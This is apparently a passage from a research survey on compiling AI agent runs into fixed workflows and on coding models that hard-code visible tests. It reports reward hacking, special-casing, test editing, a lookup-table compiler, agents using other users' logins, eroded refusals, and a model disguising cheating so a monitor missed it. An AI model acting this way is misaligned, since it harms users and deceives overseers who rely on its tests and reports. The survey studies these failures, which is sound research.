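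Running the workflow during compilation is useful only if the workflow acts on the apps themselves. In an early experiment, the compiler copied the artists from the traces into the workflow, tested the workflow against that copy and reported success. Another early workflow made every change correctly but never signaled to the system that the task was complete. The researchers fixed both problems by adding general instructions about how a workflow must interact with its surroundings.

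García-Carrasco and colleagues then tested three tasks: moving alarms, following artists of some genre, and deleting songs by release year. The workflows solved all 30 held-out cases, and the agent solved 29. The median cost was $0.000023 for a workflow and 98 times as much, $0.002276, for the agent. Building a workflow paid for itself after 31 to 50 runs. The median time fell from 46 seconds with the agent to 0.6 seconds with a workflow. The researchers don't claim that the workflows are more reliable, since a perfect score on 30 cases is compatible with a true success rate of 90%.

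Most of the saving comes from no longer sending the agent's long history to a model. The agent read about 90,000 tokens (word fragments) per run, while the workflows read 452. The workflows cost seven times as much when a large general model answered the DECIDE questions instead of a small specialized one, but they still cost about a twentieth as much as the agent. The song workflow needed no model at all, because ordinary code could extract the year and the comparison from the request.

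The three tasks had 76 test cases in total but only 20 different wordings, all of which also occurred in the full set of traces. The test therefore varied the state *s*, such as the users, dates and music libraries, but included no new requests *r*. For example, no one asked to move an alarm by 25 minutes or to leave the other alarms on. The researchers also sent each request to the right workflow themselves.

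When run repeatedly on the same traces, the compiler produced three different workflows for each task, and all nine passed every test. Some used code to read a value where others used a model. Such workflows could easily give different results on new wording, and this test would not reveal it. Sabouri and colleagues address part of the problem inside the program by attaching a condition to each value saved from an earlier run. The program checks that condition before reusing the value.

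### Reusing only the plan

The plan cache from Zhang and colleagues looks up stored templates by keyword. A small model picks the keyword for each request, such as "mean calculation" for a request to average the numbers in a document. The cache reuses a template only if its keyword matches exactly. Otherwise, a large model plans from scratch. If that run succeeds, the system makes a new template from the log, first using simple rules to remove the lengthy reasoning.

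This cleaning matters because small models handle long logs badly. On questions about company finances, the small model was 72% accurate when given the full log of an earlier run and 85.5% accurate when given the cleaned template. In a timing test on 100 such questions, 46 matched a stored plan, and the total time fell by 27%.

The keyword acts as the guard. Comparing two keywords is as quick and exact as comparing two structure numbers in a JavaScript engine. But a structure number reliably identifies an object's structure, whereas the keyword is a model's inexact summary of a sentence, so two requests that need different plans may get the same keyword.

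Reuse seems to reduce accuracy. On the finance questions, a cache with room for one plan matched 2% of requests, and the system answered 92% correctly. With room for 100 plans, it matched 46% and answered 85.5% correctly, at less than half the cost. When Zhang and colleagues also accepted similar keywords, with a similarity threshold of 60%, matches rose to 64% and accuracy fell to 77%.

Keyword caches also work better for some requests than others. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (Basu, 2026) reports a score of only 0–12% for this kind of cache on requests to a personal assistant, and attributes this to their length of three to eight words. Basu says a good key should be consistent, so that requests with the same meaning get the same key, and precise, so that requests with the same key can safely share a plan. An inconsistent key causes false alarms, and an imprecise one causes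 false passes. The cache's hit rate doesn't show whether its matches are safe, since a system that gave every request about email the same wrong key would have a perfect hit rate.

### Code for known database queries

Databases suit specialization better. Most queries are in SQL, which has a defined meaning, so an existing database engine can supply the right answer for comparison. Queries also recur often. In half of Amazon Redshift clusters, 80% of queries are exact repeats, according to figures cited in *GenDB* (Lao and Trummer, 2026).

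GenDB uses language-model agents to write a separate program for each query. The agents study the data and the hardware, choose how to store the data, plan the query and write the code, usually in C++. They then time it and rewrite the slow parts. One query in TPC-H, a standard benchmark of business questions, groups sales by two properties with three and two possible values. A general engine would use a hash table, which can handle any number of groups. GenDB's code reserves six places and calculates directly which one a row belongs to:

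```
g = returnflag * 2 + linestatus
```

The six totals take up 384 bytes and fit easily in the processor's fastest memory. But if a fourth return flag appeared in the data, this formula would point past the last place. The `6` is the same kind of assumption as the `- 40 minutes` in the alarm script, and this line doesn't check it.

On five TPC-H queries, GenDB's code was 2.8 times faster than DuckDB, a widely used general engine. It was 5.0 times faster on six queries about company filings, which were less likely to have appeared in the models' training data. *Demonstrating GenDB* (Lao and Trummer, 2026) describes a later version that was 2.4 times faster than DuckDB on TPC-H and 3.8 times faster on the filings queries, with code that cost $14 and $23 to build, respectively. This version writes one program per template, so queries that differ only in values such as dates share the same code.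 The developers test each program with varied values and databases, but acknowledge that passing these tests doesn't prove the code is right for every database.

Wehrstein, Eckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Bespoke OLAP*, go further and generate a whole database engine for one workload. They start from what they call a contract, which consists of the database's structure, a set of query templates with permitted ranges for their values, and the data itself. An agent first decides how to store the data, then writes correct code for each template, and only then makes it faster. After every change, the system compares results with DuckDB's and undoes changes that make the engine slower.

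Using a single processor core, the finished engines ran TPC-H 11 times faster than DuckDB and a set of queries about films 45 times faster. Much of the speedup came from tailored storage. For instance, the TPC-H engine sorts sales by shipping date, so a query about one month can skip most of the table. In a separate experiment without tailored storage, the speedup on TPC-H was 5.2 times instead of 12.4. The paper's experiments cost $276 and $303 and took 10 to 30 hours, although it describes the cost of generating an engine as a few dollars.

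The system also uses the contract as a guard, sending any query outside it to a general engine. This check can be exact because templates are precisely defined. However, it covers only the request, and the code also depends on the data. The tests vary the values in each query and use several scaled-down versions of the dataset, but these versions probably share many of the original's regularities.

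*GenDB-V* (Lao and Trummer, 2026) found wrong answers in the code that Bespoke OLAP produced for 16 of 28 templates. The code relied on unstated assumptions about the data, such as that no two nations have the same name. The engine does check its data to some extent, since it rejected all 86 databases that agents had built to expose slow code, and DuckDB handled the queries instead. But those rejections don't show that the engine checks every assumption its code makes.

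Lao and Trummer instead have the agents prove their code correct for every database that satisfies the declared rules. Code that relies on unique nation names can't pass unless somebody has declared that names are unique, so the proof exposes hidden assumptions. The proved code was still 5.7 times faster than DuckDB on TPC-H. This approach requires a formal definition of the right answer, which a request to "disable the rest" does not have.

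### Deciding that a new request fits

Li, Wu and Tan (2025), in *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent*, measured how accurately their system decides whether a request can reuse a stored plan. The system classifies the request, removes details such as places and dates, and compares what is left with earlier requests. Requests for a ticket from Hefei to Beijing and for one from Changsha to Shanghai can then share a plan. Of the requests the system approved for reuse, 99.3% could reuse a stored plan, and it approved 95.1% of all the requests that could.

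The precision is less impressive than it looks, because about 98% of the requests in the test were suitable for reuse, and a guard that approved everything would have scored nearly as well. The published rates and counts imply that only about 54 requests were unsuitable and the system wrongly approved about 17 of them, nearly a third.

| System | What it specializes on | How a later request reaches it | Is there a measured way to decide that the request fits? |
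|---|---|---|---|
| *TraceCompiler* | Several runs of one task | Similarity to earlier requests | No, the developers did not test it |
| Typed workflows, García-Carrasco and colleagues | Several runs of one task | The researchers assign it | No, they leave this for future work |
| Agentic Plan Caching, Zhang and colleagues | The plan from one run | Exact match of a keyword written by a model | Yes, they measured wrong and missed matches |
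| AgentReuse, Li and colleagues | The plan from one request | Type of request, then similarity without the details | Yes, but with few unsuitable requests in the test |
| GenDB, Lao and Trummer | One query template, the data and the hardware | Same template | Not for changed data |
| Bespoke OLAP, Wehrstein and colleagues | A set of query templates and one dataset | Query within the contract | Exact rule for queries, incomplete check of the data |

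## What specialization to one request can break

Before a guard can check whether a request fits, someone has to decide what the specialized behavior must preserve. A compiler's specialized code only has to match the general code, but an agent's runs vary and are sometimes wrong. So for agents it is more useful to list separate invariants, which are properties that the specialized behavior should keep wherever the general system has them.

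| Invariant | Example of a loss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Variation: the system handles values that differ between requests | A script always moves the alarm 40 minutes earlier | Measured in compiled workflows |
| Completion: it does every part of the job | A workflow makes the changes but never reports that it has finished | One observed case |
| Authority: it acts only with the permission of the person it is serving | A script logs in as the user whose request it came from | Measured in agents with shared memory, inferred for compiled workflows |
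| Required checks: it keeps the lookups, confirmations and refusals that the task demands | A compiler removes a policy lookup because no later step uses the text | Measured in agents that reuse past strategies, inferred for compiled workflows |
| Oversight: people can monitor and test it | A replay produces no reasoning for a monitor to read | Mostly inferred |
| Consistency: the same request in the same state has the same result | Specialization usually improves this | Measured |

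### Variation between requests

The alarm workflow that García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled from one trace solved four of ten cases. Their song workflow solved two of ten when compiled from one trace and all ten when compiled from three. In the song task, the agent must remove songs by release year, such as all songs released before 2021, and both the year and the comparison ("before", "after", "in or before", "in or after") vary between requests. Given a single trace, the compiler treated that trace's comparison as part of the procedure. It also wrote code to read the wording of that one request, and the code failed when another request was worded differently.

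Most of these failures were partial. AppWorld runs eight tests per case, and the one-trace workflows passed 59 of 80 on the alarms and 54 of 80 on the songs. A workflow that moves an alarm in the wrong direction can still switch off the right alarms, so a user who glances at the phone may not notice the mistake.

Three traces were enough because these requests vary in few ways. The alarm and song tasks had only six distinct wordings each. The researchers acknowledge that a task could still fail after ten traces if it varied in a way that the first three did not. For example, ten traces with "before 2021" contain no more information about how to handle "after" than one does.

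A compiler can also leave a value open when it has little evidence. Of the twelve workflows compiled from one to ten traces, five included a step in which a model read a value, such as the cutoff year, from the request. All 50 test runs of those five workflows succeeded. The extra model call costs money, but it handles wording that doesn't appear in the traces.

Sabouri and colleagues tested more directly what a single run contributes. They had an agent write programs for data-analysis requests from WorkBench, a benchmark of simulated office work. The agent worked from a successful run, from the request's template (the request with blanks for the values that vary), or from both. They tried the programs on the original requests, on unseen requests with the same templates, and on composite tasks that combine several requests. Programs written from a template had perfect scores throughout. Programs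 written from a run alone had perfect scores only on the original requests, and scored as low as 0.53 on the other tasks.

In a template, somebody has already marked which parts of the request can change, information that a trace lacks. WorkBench has templates because its developers generated the requests from them. An ordinary user's request has no such marks, so somebody has to work out what varies, either by asking the user or by collecting different requests.

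Even a template wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers told the agent only to write a program, accuracy was 0.96 for programs written from templates and 0.88 for those written from runs, and the programs failed on reworded requests and edge cases. Accuracy reached 1.00 after they also told it to plan first, turn decisions into rules, and limit model calls to certain parts of the program.

Adding the run to the template still reduced average model calls per run from 1.8 to 1.5, because the program could use stored values more often. It also exposed a shortcut that the original agent had taken when adding up numbers. The compiling agent noticed the shortcut while planning and corrected it, but a less careful compiler could have made it permanent.

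### Why a trace doesn't reveal the valid domain

During a recorded run, the alarm is labeled "Wake up", the request contains "earlier", the amount is 40 minutes, the phone has three alarms, the app is a certain version, and the day is Tuesday. The script depends on only some of these conditions.

Let *C* be the set of conditions that held during the run, and *K* the subset that the script needs. The valid domain consists of the cases in which every condition in *K* holds. If *C* has *n* members, there are 2ⁿ possibilities for *K*, or 64 for the six conditions above. The script may need all six, in which case a guard should stop it on Wednesday, or it may need none, and the trace is equally compatible with both.

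Now suppose that we have a second trace, in which a set *F* of those conditions no longer holds, and that the agent handled this request correctly. We can compare the agent's actions with what the script would have done:

- If the script would have done the same, it needs none of the conditions in *F*, so *K* ∩ *F* = ∅.
- If the script would have done something wrong, it needs at least one of them, so *K* ∩ *F* ≠ ∅.

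The comparison settles whether the direction matters if only the direction changed. If the alarm changed too, a wrong result doesn't show which change caused it. If every trace comes from the same version of the app, no number of traces can show whether the version matters.

A compiler also has limited observations, but it needs them only to predict whether `a` and `b` will be integers next time. Integer addition requires integers by definition, so the compiler can write the right guard after a single call. With an agent, the same few traces have to be used both to predict what will happen next and to infer what the script needs.

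The payment example in *TraceCompiler* shows how easily people misread that evidence. Its developers had wrongly inferred that the workflow needed two ways of finding a recipient, and their first correction was wrong too. Their test program had left out the name and page number when searching the user's Venmo friends, so it retrieved only the first page of the full list. The search appeared to work for one of the three requests, but with the missing values restored, it worked for two.

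Finding out what a script needs therefore takes experiments that change a condition or try another path, and those experiments can have bugs too. More traces from the same agent may not help much. *TraceCompiler* acknowledges that its AppWorld traces, which all came from one kind of agent, may reflect that agent's habits rather than the structure of the tasks.

Traces don't even determine what a workflow should take as input. When García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled the same traces three times, the resulting workflows took three different sets of inputs. All three were reasonable, because a trace contains both the values the agent received and the values it looked up, and doesn't show which ones a later caller will provide. The researchers had to specify the inputs themselves.

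### Finishing the job

They also had to specify how a job ends, because the early workflow read the account again to confirm its changes but never reported completion. In AppWorld, every successful trace ends with a call that reports the task as complete, and the task doesn't count as complete without it.

More traces wouldn't have fixed this, since every trace already included the call. The difficulty was working out its purpose. In the traces, the agent appears to use the call to end its own session, so a compiler could easily conclude that a workflow with no session to end doesn't need it. In an office, the equivalent step might be closing a support ticket or notifying the person who asked for the work.

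This happened once during development, so it is evidence that the failure can occur, but not of how often. An ordinary compiler doesn't have this problem with a function that ends by sending a message, because sending is an effect outside the program. The compiler has to keep it whether or not the message seems important.

### Acting for the wrong person

In a browser, speculatively compiled code runs in the same process as the interpreter and with the same permissions. But a workflow compiled from one person's request may later run for somebody else, or for the same person after their permissions have changed.

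A stored plan also contains assumptions about permissions, because the permissions a task requires depend on how the agent does it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of one plan that needs sensitive local files and another that sends information to an outside service. The system may run a stored plan only if the current user has granted every permission it requires. If any are missing, a system that reuses one fixed plan can only stop or ask for more access, whereas an agent that makes a new plan can look for a less intrusive way to do the task.

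A script that contains the first user's login is more dangerous than one that stops, because no permission check fails. The design of *TraceCompiler* avoids this by compiling one workflow per task and filling in the credentials separately for each user. The workflows from García-Carrasco and colleagues also take the user's details as input, and they passed held-out cases with new users.

No published experiment appears to have measured how often compiled workflows act with the wrong person's authority. The closest evidence comes from So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, who studied agents that share a memory across users. The researchers stored 763 past logins from AppWorld's 99 simulated users and separated the path to harm into three steps:

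P(harm) = P(exposed) × P(used | exposed) × P(changed | used)

The terms are the probabilities that another user's login reaches the agent's prompt, that the agent then uses it, and that this changes the other user's account. In the main configuration, another user's login appeared for 84.7% of the apps the tasks needed, but the agents rarely used those logins. One DeepSeek model used them in none of 60 runs with one style of note and in three of 60 with another.

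In a much harder test, the researchers replaced the user's own login for one app with another user's valid login and presented it as a record from the user's earlier sessions. Each of the seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol, used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15. Since the memory contained a false record and no correct alternative, these figures don't estimate how often the problem would occur in normal use.

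In 29 runs, an agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another person's login. In one of them, it bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed all nine tests. A workflow's perfect score on AppWorld is therefore weaker evidence that it acted with proper authority than that it completed the task.

When the memory held the logins in short notes about earlier sessions, naming the owner in each note reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 runs. Naming the wrong owner brought back much of the misuse, which is why So and colleagues recommend taking the name from an authenticated source. A compiled workflow could carry a similar record of whose values it contains, but something has to check that record. A script that just uses a stored login has no step that could check the name, so its P(used | exposed) is 1.

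An agent can also apply one person's preferences to another. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) examines agents whose shared memory labels each preference with its owner and whose instructions prioritize the current user's preferences. The agents still sometimes applied somebody else's. In one failed case, the current user wanted extra ice in a milk tea, and another user had earlier ordered the same drink hot.

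Permission can also expire. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that authority may narrow over time but must never silently widen again. Under this rule, a script that worked on Monday may not keep using access that its user withdrew on Tuesday, even if the old token still works. Ding and colleagues found that only 72 of the 435 works they surveyed dealt with authority, and that almost no system rechecks a stored procedure when reusing it.

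### Checks that look like waste

Suppose a support agent receives a refund request. It looks up the purchase, reads a policy that allows refunds within 30 days, sees that the purchase is 12 days old, and pays the refund. The payment call contains the customer's account and the amount, but nothing from the policy.

A compiler that looks for unnecessary steps may remove the policy lookup. *TraceCompiler* treats a call's output as dead if no later argument, decision that the compiler keeps, or part of the final answer depends on it. The lookup did affect a decision, but the agent may never have written that decision down. The compiler has a separate label for calls that a policy requires, but applying it correctly takes knowledge from outside the trace, because a successful run looks the same whether the check was required or the agent was just being careful.

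In ordinary source code, the rule would look something like `if (days > 30) refuse()`, and a speculative compiler could leave the refusal out of its fast code only if it put a guard in its place. But the trace contains only the path on which the refund went through. Compilers that work from traces also usually learn from successful runs, as in the experiments by García-Carrasco and colleagues, where every trace was a success. If the agent correctly refused other requests, those refusals never reach the compiler.

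Confirmations have the same problem. A trace may contain the question "Send $200 to Sam?" and the answer "yes". A script that skips the question, or fills in "yes" as a constant, reproduces the recorded payment but sends money without approval on the next request.

No one seems to have measured how often trace compilers remove such checks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) has the best related evidence, from tests of agents that learn from their own earlier work. A coding agent based on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software problems for three rounds and summarized its strategies. The researchers then put those strategies in its prompt and gave it harmful programming requests. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused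 nor succeeded.

The reused strategies alone weakened an unrelated safeguard, even though nobody had changed the model or told it to stop refusing. But the agent still called a model for every request, so it could have refused. A workflow made only of code can refuse only where its compiler included a refusal, so the danger is more serious there, though we can't tell from the experiment how common it is.

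Shao and colleagues also tested whether past success can lead an agent to neglect what the current case requires. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of earlier actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of 2025 chose an action that had worked well before but went against the interests of the user or the business. One medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. A service agent could learn to offer unrequested refunds because earlier refunds had earned good ratings. The researchers designed the histories to be misleading, so the percentage measures the models' vulnerability and doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice.

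### What monitors and tests can still see

Some monitors read an agent's reasoning to look for mistakes or harmful intentions. Specialization can remove that reasoning. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens et al., 2026) describes workflows for healthcare and other businesses that run without any further model calls after compilation. Such a workflow still produces a record of its tool calls, but no new reasoning. If it moves an alarm earlier when the user asked for later, a monitor can catch the mistake only by comparing the request with the action. The reasoning in the original trace is about a different request, for which "earlier" was correct.

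Self's programmers could use deoptimization to inspect what optimization had hidden. A compiled workflow has no equivalent way to recover the reasoning an agent would have done, because that reasoning never took place. An agent could explain the step afterwards, but its explanation would be new reasoning, not a record of why the script acted.

Tests of the general system also don't cover the new artifact. An agent may refuse every harmful request in a safety test and still write a workflow with no way to refuse. Testing one compiled workflow doesn't show that the next one is safe either, since García-Carrasco and colleagues got three different workflows for each task from the same traces. Shao and colleagues found a related problem in agents that write and save their own tools. Agents built on leading 2025 models created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in more than 76% of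 cases. A test that checks only the agent's answers could miss a flaw in a saved tool, and the flaw would recur each time the tool was used.

In other ways, specialization makes oversight easier. The workflows from García-Carrasco and colleagues list every operation and the permitted answers to every multiple-choice question, so a reviewer can inspect them before they run on anyone's account. Sabouri and colleagues point out that developers can run standard software tests on the ordinary code and check the model calls separately. These checks help only if someone does them, and neither paper measures whether reviewers find the mistakes. No published study appears to compare how many errors monitors catch in an agent's runs and in compiled replays of the same tasks, so we can't say whether specialization makes oversight better or worse overall.

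### Consistency can improve

Sabouri and colleagues ran their programs repeatedly on 120 WorkBench tasks. Any program or agent that needed a model used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The programs gave correct results and made identical tool calls on every run. The researchers also gave the programs and agents new requests that used the same templates, and compared whether each system repeated the sequence of tools from the first request.

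| System | Solved the new request | Repeated the tool sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled program | 100% | 100% |
| Agent with written guidance from an earlier run | 96% | 98% |
| Agent without guidance | 90% | 78% |

The difference was much larger on composite tasks, where the guided agent's accuracy fell to 23% while the programs remained correct and identical on every run. A stronger model would probably narrow the gap, but it would still have to make a new series of decisions each time.

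The programs retained some randomness. They contained 49 model calls for interpreting inputs and 20 for writing replies. Stored values replaced the model in 37 of the 49 input calls, so results could still vary in the other 12 and in the replies. Sabouri and colleagues describe this as localizing the variation, so testers know where to look for it.

But a consistent program can repeat the same mistake. Suppose an agent misreads one request in ten, and its mistakes are independent from run to run. The chance that it makes a mistake in all three of three runs is 0.1³, or one in 1,000, so repeating the work and comparing the results will usually reveal a problem. The alarm script, however, always subtracts 40 minutes, so it gets "40 minutes later" wrong every time. Three copies that start from the same alarm setting will produce the same wrong time, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

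## Models that hard-code the cases they can see

Whoever compiles `- 40 minutes` into an alarm script has only a few recorded runs to go on. A coding model can write equally narrow code even when it has a full description of the task. Programmers usually give the model that description along with tests, which run its code on particular inputs and compare the results with expected ones. If the model can read the tests, it can write code that returns the expected results without computing them. Researchers call this special-casing. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which classifies the ways coding agents game their rewards, lists it as visible-test overfitting, a category that includes code that branches on sample inputs or expected strings.

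### Constants without a general path

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The model can see four tests, which expect "no" for 1900 and 2023 and "yes" for 2000 and 2024. This function passes them all:

```
def is_leap(year):
    if year in (1900, 2023):
        return False
    else:
        return True
```

It is wrong for about three years in four, since it calls every year except those two a leap year. In compiler terms, the model has folded observed results into constants without a guard or a general path. A guarded version would look like this:

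```
KNOWN = {1900: False, 2000: True, 2023: False, 2024: True}

def is_leap(year):
    if year in KNOWN:
        return KNOWN[year]
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

The constants now apply only to the four years they came from, and every other year uses the calendar rule. Storing the answers is pointless when the rule runs this fast, but it would make sense if the rule took an hour. A programmer who didn't know the rule could replace the last line with an error message, and the function would still never give a wrong answer. All three versions pass the four tests, so a perfect score doesn't show which one the model wrote.

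*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger case, in which coding agents were asked to build a C compiler. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, indexed by a hash (a short fingerprint) of each program's text. Its "compiler" looked up the program and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests, which the agent never saw.

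The lookup was sound enough, because a matching fingerprint is about as exact as a guard can be and a program that takes no input always prints the same thing. The table lacked a general path for programs it didn't contain. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. If unknown programs had been passed to that compiler, the combination would have scored at least 97% on the visible tests and about 43% on the held-out ones. But the search procedure around the agent kept the candidate with the best visible score, so it selected the table alone.

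Special-casing can also add a wrong constant while leaving the general code intact. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives the example of a function that should recognize primes, with a faulty test that expects 7 not to be prime. A model can pass by adding `if x == 7: return False` to correct code. The new line has the form of a guard, and every other number still reaches the general code, but the result is wrong whenever the condition holds. No check on the input can repair that, so somebody has to compare the result with the description or with an independent evaluator.

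### Measured rates in 2025 and 2026

Zhong and colleagues built their benchmark from such contradictions. They took 349 bug-fixing tasks in real Python projects from SWE-bench and 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and altered the tests so that no correct solution could pass. Their instructions told the model to prioritize the description over the tests and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so any pass counts as cheating.

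The "one-off" version changes a single expected value. The "conflicting" version adds a second test that expects a different result for the same input, such as both 4 and 5 for `f(2)`. No ordinary function can pass both tests, even if it special-cases the input. One model counted the calls and gave a different answer the second time. Another returned an object that compared as equal to any text.

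In October 2025, Zhong and colleagues reported that GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. These rates include all kinds of cheating. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly used special-casing, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. A Claude model's cheating rate is therefore a poor guide to how often it hard-codes answers.

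Anthropic also gives its models impossible coding problems. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for how often that model cheated with and without an instruction not to. The technology site All Things How gives the corresponding figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

| Model | Published | Tasks | Looser instructions | Instructions against cheating |
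|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | Conflicting contest problems | 92% | 1% |
| o3 | October 2025 | Conflicting contest problems | Over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | Conflicting SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | October 2025 | Conflicting SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | Anthropic's impossible problems | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Anthropic's impossible problems | 37.5% | 20% |
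| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | Anthropic's impossible problems | 45% | 12.5% |

Clearer instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short contest problems but made little difference in large projects. Anthropic's percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which would fit a test of only 40 attempts. If so, the gap between 45% and 37.5% is three attempts and could be chance, but the drop from 45% to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 is too large for that.

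Impossible tasks show what a model does when it can't succeed honestly. Zhao and colleagues used 30 solvable tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests cover one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine the same features without adding requirements. The researchers measure the gap between the two pass rates:

Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed)

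In the May 2026 results, nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. Anthropic's agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points between its visible and held-out scores. Hard-coding explains only a small part of such gaps, because deliberate exploits like the compiler table were rare. More often, an agent wrote database commands that worked separately but failed together. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The agent had failed to build the general system, but its code contained no stored answers.

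The two benchmarks seem to give conflicting results for stronger models, which generally cheated more in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues but had smaller gaps in those by Zhao and colleagues. Differences in design explain much of the conflict. On an impossible task, a more skilled model can raise its score only by cheating better, whereas on a solvable task its skill also helps it do the work.

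The published figures for newer models measure a related behavior. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The result is encouraging, but a model can hard-code a test without going beyond its authorized target.

### Why training can favor it

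Coding models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score is the share of visible tests passed, all three leap-year functions earn the same reward. On a hard task, hard-coding earns more. If genuine attempts pass 30% of the time and hard-coded ones always pass, their average rewards are 0.3 and 1, so training can make hard-coding common even if the model rarely tries it at first.

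The same pressure exists without any training, since the search that chose the C compiler table only picked the highest score. There is less evidence from training itself, but Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, reports how often cheating earned a reward during training. A classifier looked for attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. It flagged such attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for the recent models it compared, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. In a large family of coding tasks, cheating earned a reward in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, against 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. So the great majority of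 attempts earned no reward. However, this definition would not cover a model that copied expected values from visible tests, because those tests are part of the task's own materials.

One remedy is to change what earns a reward. Some of Anthropic's computer-use training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, which rewarded guessing. On new tasks without this flaw, every production Claude model still tried to guess the login in every run. Anthropic then audited its computer-use tasks and found that about half rewarded shortcuts or made them possible. It temporarily removed those tasks from future training and added others that discourage shortcuts. The card can't show whether this worked, because the changes apply to later models. Anthropic had tested the tasks for shortcuts before, but the older models it used weren't capable enough to find some of them. In a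 separate 2026 assessment of security incidents, Anthropic says reducing this kind of behavior gets harder as models advance.

Hiding the tests works more directly, since a model can't copy values it can't see. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, hiding them cut successful cheating on SWE-bench to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Giving the models read-only access to the tests restored their performance on those tasks. This stopped them from editing the tests, which was how Opus 4.1 mostly cheated, but not from special-casing.

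Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on solvable SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the average cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

Zhao and colleagues tried more thorough visible tests, including some that combined features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for a database, but rose by 25 points for the C compiler, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once. Better tests help an agent that could do the work but had no reason to, while an agent that can't do the work gets more cases to fit.

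### Verified against its own copy

An agent can also hard-code the environment in which it tests a program. In the early experiment by García-Carrasco and colleagues, the compiler agent checked its Spotify workflow against its own copy of the artist data and reported success. The check was circular because the copy and the expected result came from the same traces, so they would have agreed even if the workflow couldn't reach Spotify.

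Nothing suggests the agent was trying to deceive anyone. Its specification had not yet ruled out a simulated system, and the researchers treated the failure as an omission in their own documents. They added a rule that operations are the workflow's only way to read or change the system, so any value an operation returns has to come from that system. According to the compiler's instructions, a workflow that answers from data it carries also automatically reproduces the trace without checking anything. These are written rules, and the automatic validation before a run checks only the workflow's form, which can be valid even when a list of artists is a copy.

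The researchers also kept the held-out cases, their reference actions and their grading material out of the agent's workspace, and rebuilt the workspace for every compilation. Otherwise, the agent could have hard-coded the expected results, and the test would have measured its access to the answers. A workflow that acted on a private copy of the apps could not have passed the held-out cases, because AppWorld inspects the simulated apps themselves.

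But because the traces contained every wording in the test, a workflow could still have used a six-row table mapping each known alarm sentence to the right alarm, direction and amount. It would have passed all ten alarm cases but could not have handled a seventh sentence. The published alarm workflow doesn't use such a table, but its test score alone isn't enough to establish that.

### When the author hides the assumption

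The author of an openly specialized program says which cases it handles and what should happen to the rest. Special-cased code looks like a general function, so its caller has no reason to check whether 2025 is one of the years it was built for. A guard can stop the code from running on other years, but someone who knows about the assumption has to write it. The visible tests would never trigger a guard in the leap-year function, so a reward based on those tests would neither penalize nor encourage adding one.

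Reviewers can sometimes work out the assumption. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, finds numbers and strings that appear in both a program change and the tests, then has a reviewer judge each match. Common values such as 0 are usually harmless. The next step is to alter a suspicious input slightly. In the leap-year function, 1900 and 2023 would match, and trying 2022 would expose the mistake. The guarded version contains the same numbers but gives the right answer for 2022. For the C compiler, adding a blank line to a test program would probably have exposed the hard-coding, because it changes the program's fingerprint but not its meaning.

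Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 look for cheating in records of the models' work. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of cases on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one case that Opus 4 missed, the task was to replace outdated setting names in the web framework Django, and the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the outdated name priority in the code and described this as backward compatibility. The model did state an assumption, but it was false, and the monitor accepted it.

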